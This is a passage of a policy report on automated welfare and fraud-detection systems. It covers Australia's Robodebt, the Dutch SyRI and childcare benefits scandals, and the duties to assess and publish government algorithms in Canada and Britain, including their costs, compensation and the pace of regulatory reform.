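Governments in Australia and the Netherlands automated parts of their welfare systems without adequate checks, and both were still bearing the financial costs in late 2026. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of people for debts it calculated unlawfully. The Dutch tax authority used risk scores to help choose which families' childcare benefits to investigate and then demanded sums that ruined many of them. The pressure came from budgets and from politicians who had promised to stop fraud, not from rivals.

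### A debt made by averaging

Robodebt ran in various versions from 2015 to 2019. Australia's Department of Human Services compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with tax office records, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". A person's entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. With averaging, the department assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

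Suppose the part-time cook lived in Australia and worked full time from July to December, earning A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The restaurant then closed. From January to June the cook received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in all. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The cook earned nothing during those months, so every payment was correct.

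The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which the cook had no job. On that income the benefit should have been only A$50:

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

The software calculates that the department overpaid the cook by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and the cook receives a demand for A$5,850 despite owing nothing.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the people most likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

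The cook could get the debt cancelled by producing payslips, which might be five years old and from an employer that no longer existed. Before Robodebt, officials had usually looked for this evidence themselves. Under Robodebt, the department treated silence as agreement and used the average. Some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department passed some of their debts to private collectors.

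### A$1.7 billion in promised savings

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Around 381,000 of them came under pressure to repay almost A$752 million. Other counts are higher, including the figure of 526,000 people from the royal commission into the scheme, reported in Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

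The government had expected Robodebt to raise A$1.7 billion. Instead, Eureka Street reports, the scheme cost it a net A$565.2 million. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten quotes the commission's estimate that the total cost was A$971.4 million. The difference, about A$406 million, is what the scheme saved, so it cost more than twice as much as it brought in, even before the later compensation.

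That compensation came in two rounds. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. The interest came to less than A$300 for each person the government had pursued. After the royal commission reported in 2023, the claimants' lawyers appealed for more. They told SBS, a public broadcaster, that new evidence supported their allegation that very senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The case settled without a trial on that allegation. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

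Adding this settlement to the commission's figure brings the government's net loss to about A$1.1 billion. The A$751 million in refunds differs from this loss because the government should never have collected that money. But the people who paid it went without it, in some cases for years.

### From recommendation to announcement in three years

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations on 7 July 2023. One was that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions in public services. Under this recommendation, people should have a clear way to seek review, and departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works. Departments should also make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Another recommendation was that the government consider giving a new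 or existing body the power to audit such systems.

The government had still not introduced such a law by December 2026. In 2023 it agreed to consider the framework and accepted that it must make automation more transparent and offer clear routes to review, according to Brookes's *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government likewise promised only to consider an oversight body. Brookes's *Robodebt ruins* reports that the government set aside more than A$10 million for the framework and for reviving the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog that an earlier government had abolished.

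A public consultation opened on 13 November 2024, 16 months after the commission reported, and closed two months later. The Attorney-General's Department published its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), in August 2025. The summary described the department as still "considering" a framework. In July 2026, ministers announced in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* that they would "develop a framework" for federal agencies, but they did not commit to a bill or a date.

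Ministers have not explained the delay. Some of the work is complicated, because a general law has to fit every existing law that authorises automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, counts 46 instances of such primary legislation, some with safeguards and some without. A new attorney-general also took office after the May 2025 election, which may have added some months to the delay.

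But difficulty can't explain why three years passed without a bill. The same paper cites a September 2024 law, on a register of the sender names that appear on text messages, as an example with more complete safeguards, so the government knew how to write them. On 7 September 2026 an independent member of parliament introduced a full bill, described in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), from the parliamentary tracker OPAX, records no vote on it.

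Most of the three years passed between the formal steps. The most likely explanation is that the government gave the reform low priority, having promised only to consider it. There is no sign that fear of foreign competition held it back, and ministers argued in their announcement that safeguards build the trust people need before they adopt AI. Nobody has published evidence that the government was slow to regulate automation because it relies on it, though that is possible.

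Officials have filled part of the gap. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal laws, tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make decisions under legislation. This is sensible, but it would not have fixed Robodebt by itself. Even if Parliament had authorised a computer to decide, income averaging would still have produced debts that the benefit rules did not support.

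The problem has recurred. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of a faulty IT system and failures to follow social security policy (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. An audit body like the one the commission recommended could have settled that dispute before the penalties resumed.

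### SyRI and the argument for secrecy

In the Netherlands, the best-known court ruling on automated welfare checks concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication). The government used this system to link records held by different public bodies, compare them with a risk model, and flag people for possible investigation for benefit or tax fraud. Low water use, for example, could suggest that someone did not live at the address on their claim. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* points out that the person might instead collect rainwater, live frugally or have a broken meter.

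The Dutch social affairs ministry decided in 2017 to keep its risk models secret. A year later, members of the liberal party D66 drafted a motion asking the ministry to publish the algorithms or, if that was impossible, to allow a technical audit. The responsible minister, Tamara van Ark, strongly advised against the motion, and the party never put it to a vote. Van Ark warned that offenders could change their behaviour if they knew the models.

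On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but it could not tell whether the law struck the required fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on private life, because the state had not shown it the model or its risk factors. It called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", in a translation quoted by the legal blog Rechtenadvies (2020).

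Its author argues that the ruling does not ban risk profiling itself, and that the state could continue it under a better law. That is a fair reading, because the court objected to the missing safeguards. The state chose not to appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

Van Ark's argument still deserves an answer, because every agency that looks for fraud can make it. Disclosure does help some people evade checks. Someone who falsely claims to live in an empty flat can leave a tap running after learning that inspectors look at water meters. The agency then loses a useful clue, and honest claimants pay for the extra fraud.

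How much disclosure weakens a risk model depends on which factors are disclosed. A claimant can run a tap to raise their recorded water use but can't change the wages that an employer reports to the tax office. AlgorithmWatch adds that people already knew or could guess many of the factors in SyRI, so disclosing those would have revealed little. A court or an auditor can also examine a model in confidence, as judges may do with a credit agency's trade secrets. The argument for secrecy therefore justifies hiding some details from the public, but not refusing the audit that D66 had proposed as a fallback or withholding the model from judges. Human Rights Watch (2020) notes that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the risk calculation worked.

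An agency that fears evasion can also choose some of its cases at random. Nobody can prepare for a random check by studying the model, and the results show how much fraud the model misses. The department had even less reason to keep Robodebt's method secret. Knowing that it averaged income wouldn't have helped anyone hide a wage, but the cook would have understood what had gone wrong.

### Childcare benefits and the all-or-nothing rule

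The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a separate system from SyRI, though people often connect the two. Childcare benefit covers most of what working parents pay for a nursery or childminder. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked some of the claims later. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier applications to give each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. For some years the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. The officials did not learn why a score was high, so they could not test the suspicion they began with.

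A high score did not itself end a benefit, and much of the damage came from what officials did next. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year, and the benefit covers 90%, or €9,000. She must pay the other €1,000 but can prove she paid only €900. A proportionate correction would be €90 (90% of the unproven €100). The tax authority instead held that a parent in this position had no right to any benefit that year, and claimed back the full amount, in this case €9,000. It also opened group investigations into childcare agencies and stopped payments to many of their clients, whether or not it had evidence against them individually. Those parents may never have had a high score.

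The families often had low incomes, and many had a migration background. Some lost their homes or jobs. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the government's answers in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, 2026). Their children have claims too, and *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) cites a ruling published on 25 November 2026 that holds the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

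The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and in March 2026 the government expected to need no more than €11.6 billion in total. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment. These payments account for about a quarter of the money spent. The rest covers items such as debts, further damages, support for families, and the operation itself. The government aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that date, and that a year's delay costs about €200 million.

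### Poor records make the repair expensive too

The recovery operation has struggled with the same trade-off between speed and care. Its quick first test rejected 14,805 parents who were later recognised as victims after a full assessment. They make up about a third of all recognised victims. The full assessments and objections took so long that courts ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date. It missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases.

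Missing records may also make a dispute over compensation impossible to resolve. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources close to the assessments. NRC found that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. If that is right, the error cost at least €600 million.

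The finance ministry calls the report incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit because they supposedly never answered a letter. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the old mailing records show only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. The ministry says it could identify this group only by reassessing everyone, which it refuses to do because it has promised recognised parents certainty.

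Both sides may be partly right. The records can't prove that a parent ignored the letter or that the tax authority treated the parent unfairly. A dated log of each letter, each reply and the official's reason for stopping the benefit would have cost very little at the time. It would have helped victims get their money sooner and protected the state against unfounded claims.

### The Dutch algorithm register

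In January 2021, after the scandal, the Dutch parliament asked for a register of the algorithms that public bodies use. The government opened one in December 2022. Each entry describes what a system is for, which data it uses, and how people are involved in the decision. The government set ministries a target of entering their most important algorithms by the end of 2025, but no general law required public bodies to use the register, either when it opened or in 2025. As a result, most reported AI systems are missing from it.

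If the tax authority's entry in the childcare case had listed nationality among the model's inputs, a lawyer or journalist might have objected years earlier. But the agency writes its own entry, and one that mentioned only "applicant data" would not have revealed the use of nationality. The entry also wouldn't have covered the all-or-nothing rule, which was an interpretation of the law and not part of the model. The EU's database for high-risk AI, now postponed, will be compulsory for welfare systems.

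### The savings and the bill

The two cases are easier to compare by what they cost than by what they saved.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Savings the government expected | A$1.7 billion | No reliable figure for the risk model |
| Savings it achieved | About A$406 million | No reliable figure |
| People affected | 433,000 to 526,000 | 43,753 recognised parents by the end of 2025 |
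| Refunds and compensation | A$751 million refunded; A$112 million in interest; A$475 million in the second settlement | About €1.7 billion in basic compensation by the end of 2025 |
| Cost to the state | About A$1.1 billion after savings, including the second settlement | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025; up to €11.6 billion expected |

The Dutch model only chose whom to investigate, so its savings are hard to separate from the effects of extra staff and the harsh rule. It would have needed to save an enormous amount to justify the result. One of the frauds that provoked the crackdown, in which Bulgarian migrants claimed benefits using Dutch addresses, involved an estimated €4 million. Deterring future fraud is worth more than the loss from one case, but hardly thousands of times more.

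The Dutch bill is up to €265,000 per recognised parent, compared with roughly A$2,600 per person for Robodebt on the lower count. The Dutch families generally suffered greater financial harm, but the figures also reflect political choices. The Netherlands promised broad recovery, including help with debts, while Australia mostly returned the money and paid modest compensation. A low bill can therefore mean that victims bore more of the loss.

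In both countries the savings and the costs came at different times. Ministers could count Robodebt's expected savings in the budget before the department had recovered any money, and their successors paid the compensation. In terms of the break-even rule, the people who decided to skip the checks bore almost none of the loss. The royal commission recommended that departments document the assumptions and data sources behind such savings and give them to the finance department to test.

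### Would more checking have stopped it?

A small test would have exposed the errors in income averaging. Officials could have taken 1,000 old cases with complete payslips and compared the true debt in each with the averaged one. At two hours a case and an assumed A$100 an hour, this would have cost A$200,000, a tiny fraction of what the government lost.

It might also have changed nothing, because officials already had reason to doubt the scheme. In 2014 lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. In 2018 an outside law firm took a similar view in draft advice, but the department never had it finalised. The commission recommended that departments finalise such advice within three months or record why they had not. It also found, in a passage that Shorten read out, that one minister, Stuart Robert, had cited figures on the accuracy of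 the debts "which he knew could not be right".

Outside bodies also checked the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each ruling cancelled only that claimant's debt. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level decisions, so other claimants might never hear of them. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the scheme continued. The commission later recommended a legal duty for agency heads to help with the Ombudsman's investigations and a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information, because an outside investigator who depends on the agency for documents can easily miss important ones.

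The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA notes, and continued until November 2019. As a rough estimate from these dates, an auditor with access to the legal advice and the power to suspend the scheme could have prevented almost three years of wrongful debts. These were probably most of the scheme's wrongful debts, since the department began using the system on a large scale only in the second half of 2016. A duty to test the system and file the result internally would probably have prevented far fewer.

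Checking the algorithm alone would have prevented a smaller share of the harm in the Netherlands than in Australia. Testing the model's results by nationality could have exposed the discrimination, but a fair model would still have sent parents to officials who claimed back a whole year's benefit over a €100 discrepancy. The highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. Judges had the files and the authority to intervene, but for years they made the same mistake as the tax authority about what the law required.

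Individual reasons for each decision and proper human review would have done more. The Ministerie van Financiën lists signs that assessors now use to recognise biased treatment, including stopping a benefit without looking at the individual case, failing to ask for a missing document, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. An official who had enough time and was allowed to use judgement could have avoided all three.

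The Dutch authorities also had warnings. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the agency had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, which became public only years later. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that Palmen now runs the recovery operation as a junior minister. Acting in 2017 could not have undone the earlier demands, but it could have spared other families and let the tax authority start repaying people years sooner.

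Not all of this applies to newer AI. Robodebt's rule was so simple that one payslip could disprove it, and it made the same mistake every time. A language model that reads claims could make different mistakes in similar cases, so testers would need to check more files and repeat the test after each update. The Dutch risk model is more like newer AI because it also learned from past cases and gave officials a score without a reason. A modern model could have read the cook's payslips, which the department had decided were too expensive for its staff to chase, and this would have removed much of the reason for averaging. It would not have helped with the 2014 legal advice, because officials had already read it.

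## Duties to publish algorithms in Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada has required federal departments to assess new automated decision systems and publish the results since April 2020. Britain told its central departments in 2024 to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use on the public. Both duties were still in force in late 2026. Unlike Colorado's first AI Act and the EU's postponed rules, they have been in effect long enough to provide some evidence on whether such duties slow a government down. That evidence is limited, partly because for years few departments published much.

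### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy of the text. The directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a score shown to an official counts even if the official makes the final decision, and that simple rules written by people count if they replace judgement. The directive would therefore cover a benefit-fraud score whether or not an official looked at the file.

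The department fills in a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about precautions carry up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the precaution points deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50% and Level III up to 75%.

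The table shows the main duties in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice that software is in use | None | Yes | Yes, with published documentation | Yes, with published documentation |
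| Explanation | General, for common results | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Final decision by a person | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval before launch | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The scoring has two odd features. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points, which lowers the score. The deduction for precautions is also all or nothing. A system with a risk score of 55% belongs in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. Earning 62 precaution points lowers the score to 47%, which allows the software to decide alone, but 61 points earn no deduction.

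### A backlog of unemployment claims

Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs the country's unemployment insurance, had a backlog of old claims whose benefit rate might need recalculating. It used a machine learning model once to sort them into likely increases, likely decreases and no change. Staff could then close the "no change" files and concentrate on the others.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives this model 27 risk points. Three were for intense public scrutiny, three for replacing a decision that a person would have made, and one for working in social assistance. The department called the effects reversible and brief, which added two points. It chose "little to no impact" for people's rights, health and finances and for the environment, each of which added one point. The remaining 14 points came from questions about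 data, including four for using personal information and four for combining several sources.

More than half the score therefore reflected how the department handled data, and the money claimants might lose added one point. The department did not qualify for the 15% deduction, and the model's 27 points put it in Level II under the version of the questionnaire then in use. Level II required the department to get one outside review, post a notice, document the system and explain any refusal, but it did not require an official to take part in individual decisions.

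According to the answers, the system logged every decision and the version that made it, staff could override it, and claimants could challenge a result. But the model could not produce reasons, so a person would have had to write them. If the part-time cook's old claim had been among the claims, the department could have closed it without the cook knowing that a recalculation was due.

The accuracy figures are more worrying. The department says that about 10% of recalculations change the benefit, and that the model identifies "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. But if 90% of files need no change, a clerk who closed files at random would also be right 90% of the time. The model may have done much better, because "accuracy" could refer to the share of unchanged files that it found. The department doesn't specify in the assessment which it meant.

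The department estimated that a claimant whose increase the model missed would lose a median of C$300 and an average of C$900. If one closed file in ten were such a case, the average loss per closed file would be C$90. This is *pL* in the break-even rule, and it is an upper limit because some of the errors would have favoured the claimant. Checking a file by hand would have been worthwhile for society if it cost less than C$90. The department would have paid for the check and saved none of that money, so it had little reason to do it.

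A similar model later scored 30 points but was placed in Level I, which requires neither outside review nor notice, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. This was probably because the questionnaire had grown, making 30 points a smaller share of the maximum. It would be 18% of today's maximum of 169. Officials may have had good reasons for adding questions, but unless they adjust the thresholds, each new question can reduce the weight of the old answers.

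### Twenty-two assessments and 409 systems

In 2024, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that departments had published only 22 assessments. The number of systems was unknown until November 2025, when the government opened a public register covering 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in the register, of which about 160 (39%) were in production.

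The two counts don't show that departments ignored the directive about 140 times. They are more than a year apart, and 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. Many of these, such as tools that summarise documents, don't make decisions about people. A better starting point is the 21% of systems that use personal information, or just under 90, though some of these are still in development and some may not need an assessment either. The register's main fields cover purpose, status, data and supplier, which isn't enough for an outsider to work out which systems should have had an assessment.

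The register also has gaps. Most of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies don't appear in it. Officials compiled the first version from existing material, including answers to parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). They left out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

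The directive has larger exemptions. It doesn't bind the armed forces or the tax agency, which its own statute excludes. National security systems and research are exempt, and so are systems from before April 2020 unless the department significantly changes them. The tax agency's exemption matters most for the public. One of the agency's registered systems searches billions of past records for fraudulent transactions.

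The directive also excludes software that only automates calculations or applies clear legal criteria. Robodebt would have been a borderline case. Dividing a yearly income by 26 is simple arithmetic, but using the result in place of payslips replaced an official's judgement about the evidence. The directive should therefore have covered it, although a department in a hurry could have argued that the system only automated a calculation.

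Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed that a senior official confirm in writing that each system complies, and that departments test systems for accuracy as well as bias and record complaints and every case in which staff override the software. But it also proposed ending the duty to release source code, on the grounds that no other government software has to meet it.

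The Government of Canada says the final changes strengthen transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. The current questionnaire's instructions mention two of the proposed changes, a duty to approve each assessment and a second reporting requirement. So the rule became stricter in the same months that the United States was telling its agencies to adopt AI faster.

A Canadian bill to regulate high-impact AI in private companies died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, appointed AI minister that May, promised a lighter approach to regulation. The fear of losing investment seems to have affected the rules for companies, which can move abroad, much more than the rules for government departments.

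### Britain's records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began in 2021 as a voluntary template. In February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use it and that it intended to extend the duty to the wider public sector, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The duty rests on government policy rather than statute.

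A record has a short summary for the general public and a longer technical part. The technical part names the team responsible and explains what the tool does, how its output feeds into a decision, what model and data it uses, and what risks the team found. According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the records also cover the role of trained staff. Departments may withhold details that would endanger safety, hamper law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people cheat. Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, a British record produces no score and creates no further duties.

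The announcement that the standard was mandatory had little effect at first. In November 2024 The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered any use of AI since then. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, counted 33 records in January 2025 and complained about the slow progress. By May there were 59, and departments had added 53 of them within a year, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

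The government then told departments to list the relevant tools they had as of March 2025 and publish a record for each by the end of that year. The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that they did so, and gives a total of 125 records. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial collection, later contained 136 records from 73 public bodies. Outsiders once had to investigate the Department for Work and Pensions' housing-benefit model through freedom of information requests, but the department is now one of the two bodies with the most records.

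The total more than doubled in under a year once someone had drawn up a list and set a deadline. This suggests that the records are not very hard to write and that departments had been late because nobody pressed them. The success is narrower than it looks, though, because each department identified its own tools and the deadline did not apply to the public bodies attached to departments.

### What the Data (Use and Access) Act loosened

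A separate British law, the wide-ranging Data (Use and Access) Act, was enacted on 19 June 2025 and changed the rules on when software may make decisions without human involvement (Fasken, 2025). The new rules took effect in February 2026.

Under the old rules, software could on its own make a significant decision about someone only if the person had explicitly agreed, a contract made it necessary, or a law authorised it. The Act keeps similar limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and lifts them for most others. A council in England could now more easily let its model stop the cook's housing benefit without involving an official. If the claim included details of a disability, the stricter limits could still apply.

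When software decides alone, the council must still give the cook information about the decision, let the cook respond, have a person step in if the cook asks, and provide a way to contest the result. All four safeguards can come after the decision, so the cook may still miss a rent payment while waiting for someone to look at the wages.

The Act also says that a decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. This helps the cook, because a council can't avoid the safeguards by having an official approve every score without reading it. But ministers can define "meaningful" by regulation, so a future government could weaken this protection without passing a new Act.

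The government defended the bill mainly as a way to raise growth. It said the bill would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That figure covered all of the bill's measures, including digital identity services and a map of underground pipes and cables, so we can infer very little from it about what automated decisions would contribute.

Ministers were pressing regulators at the same time. In December 2024 they wrote to the main regulators asking for ideas to support growth, and a month later they replaced the chair of the competition authority. They promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter. In July 2025 the Treasury announced plans to shorten the deadline for authorising a new financial firm from six months to four. The Data (Use and Access) Act also requires the data protection regulator to consider innovation and competition in its work.

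Most of this concerns how fast regulators make decisions about companies, and none of it requires a council to check benefit claims less carefully. But if an office has to finish in four months what used to take six, with the same staff, its managers will want software to do more of the reading, and they may then find the safeguards inconvenient.

Britain loosened its rule, but trade with the EU gave it a commercial reason not to abolish the safeguards, a modest example of the Brussels effect. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to Britain only while it considers British protection adequate, and British firms would have faced new costs if it had withdrawn that status. Ministers said during the bill's passage that they wanted to keep it, and the EU renewed it in December 2025.

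### Why government AI projects are slow

Canada's assessments contain some evidence of faster work. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, built an AI assistant to help staff clear a backlog of pay problems. The assistant finds the relevant rules and suggests a next step, and an employee decides. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* reports that staff spent 22% less time on each of the cases tested, which involved people temporarily doing a more senior job. The assistant's risk score was 54 before the deduction and 46 after it, which put it in Level II.

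The immigration department has used software since before 2022 to sort visitor visa applications and identify simple ones, such as those from people Canada had approved in the previous ten years. The department says this shortens processing times (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022)). In 2023, it said it had published more assessments than any other federal body and had never been found in breach of the directive (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Q-1772* (2023)).

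Both departments assessed their systems and reported faster work, but they were reporting on their own projects, so the size of the gains is uncertain. These examples also can't show how much sooner the departments would have had the tools without the questionnaire.

There seem to be no published figures on how long an assessment takes. If a department spent two hours on each of the 106 questions, which is a generous guess, it would need 212 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. Finding an outside expert and waiting for the review could add a few weeks. That would be a significant delay for a small tool that a team could otherwise launch in a month.

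It is a small cause next to the others that auditors have found. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee reported that about 28% of the British central government's IT systems were outdated in 2024. Of the 72 highest-risk systems, 21 still had no money for repairs. The committee also pointed to poor data that departments struggle to share, and to a skills shortage. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. The committee's complaint about the algorithm records was that there were too few.

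Canada's auditor general found much the same in 2023. About two thirds of the government's roughly 7,500 software applications were in poor health. The programme to replace the ageing systems behind pensions and unemployment insurance was running late, and its estimated cost had risen from C$1.75 billion to C$2.5 billion. However quickly a department completes its questionnaire, it can't use a new model to pay benefits until the model is connected to those systems.

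Procurement is slow because officials normally have to invite bids, compare suppliers and have lawyers check the contract. The checklists add to the delay. Zick and colleagues report that officials feel pressure to avoid the extra work, and that one was most often asked whether a system was risky enough to need scrutiny. Some of this added delay comes from unclear rules and would shrink if that question were answered quickly. An expert who spends a week on an assessment can't spend it building the tool, so each check delays development more when experts are scarce.

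The best evidence that checking itself can hold up a project comes from the British welfare department. In January 2025 The Guardian reported that the department had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including one meant to speed up disability payments. Officials named reliability and thorough testing among the main challenges. A prototype that never becomes reliable has failed, and skipping the tests would have exposed claimants to that failure, though a minister in a hurry could see the testing as an obstacle. Either way, the transparency record would have been a minor part of the work.

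### Too weak to slow anything?

The delay may be small because the duties require very little. A Canadian pilot used software to evaluate job candidates from their text or speech. It scored 28 after the deduction, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment using artificial intelligence (AI) to automate candidate evaluations*. That put it in Level I, so the department did not have to notify the candidates or get an outside review. The EU treats hiring software as high-risk. If a department can meet its duty for such a system by filling in a questionnaire, the absence of delay is not evidence that serious checking is quick.

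Enforcement is also weak. Departments score themselves, and officials told Zick and colleagues that some agencies don't know they have to complete a checklist, while others miss it by accident. One official described a welfare case-management product that escaped scrutiny because nobody had planned to buy AI, although an AI component determined which cases staff handled first.

Das and colleagues argue that Canada's register offers "visibility without contestability", since it describes what each tool can do but gives little information about the staff who use it, their training or how they handle mistakes. For example, the entry for a system that checks identity documents mentions near-instant verification "when certain criteria are met". A person whose document the system rejects can't learn from the entry what the criteria are or who can overrule the result. The study examined the register's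 text and not the systems, so staff may handle such cases well in practice, but the applicant has no way of knowing whether they do.

That criticism is fair, but it applies less to the longer assessments, which are much more useful to an outsider. Anyone who reads the unemployment insurance assessment can compare the 90% accuracy with the 10% of files that change and ask the department what the model added. Without the duty to publish, the question would probably never have come up. A lawyer can also learn that the system couldn't produce reasons and use that in a claimant's appeal. But the assessments help only if somebody reads them, and with a few dozen in a country of 40 million people, many may go unread.

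Canada's directive also requires a department that buys proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and allows the department to authorise outsiders to do so. When something goes wrong, this duty matters more than publication. A lawyer can write the term into a contract in very little time, and it would prevent the dispute over trade secrets that the cook's council could have had with its supplier, provided that the supplier still bids. A national government is more likely than a council to get suppliers to accept the term.

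In March 2026, British officials evaluated how much the country's records improve public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in the government's use of them, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is an awkward measure of success because a useful record can rightly reduce it, for example by revealing that a benefits model made many mistakes.

Canada has promised a fuller register by the end of 2026. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* says the register should cover how each model was trained, how departments measure success, and what they do about bias. Work on it had not started in December 2025. The government finished a public consultation in March 2026 and planned to publish the responses in the autumn. If departments then have to define "accuracy", readers could tell whether a model like the one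 for unemployment claims does better than closing files at random.

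## Lenders and Uber: firms with and without a duty to check

A Canadian department that publishes an impact assessment can't lose claimants to one that doesn't, but a firm can lose customers to a less careful rival. The loss that critics of verifiability requirements predict should therefore be easier to find among firms. In American mortgage lending, supervisors told banks to have their models independently checked. That guidance didn't cover lenders that take no deposits, and those lenders won a large share of the market. In Europe, the same rule on automated decisions applied to every ride-hailing company, and Uber was fined €825 million for suspending drivers without human review.

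### What a bank's validator does

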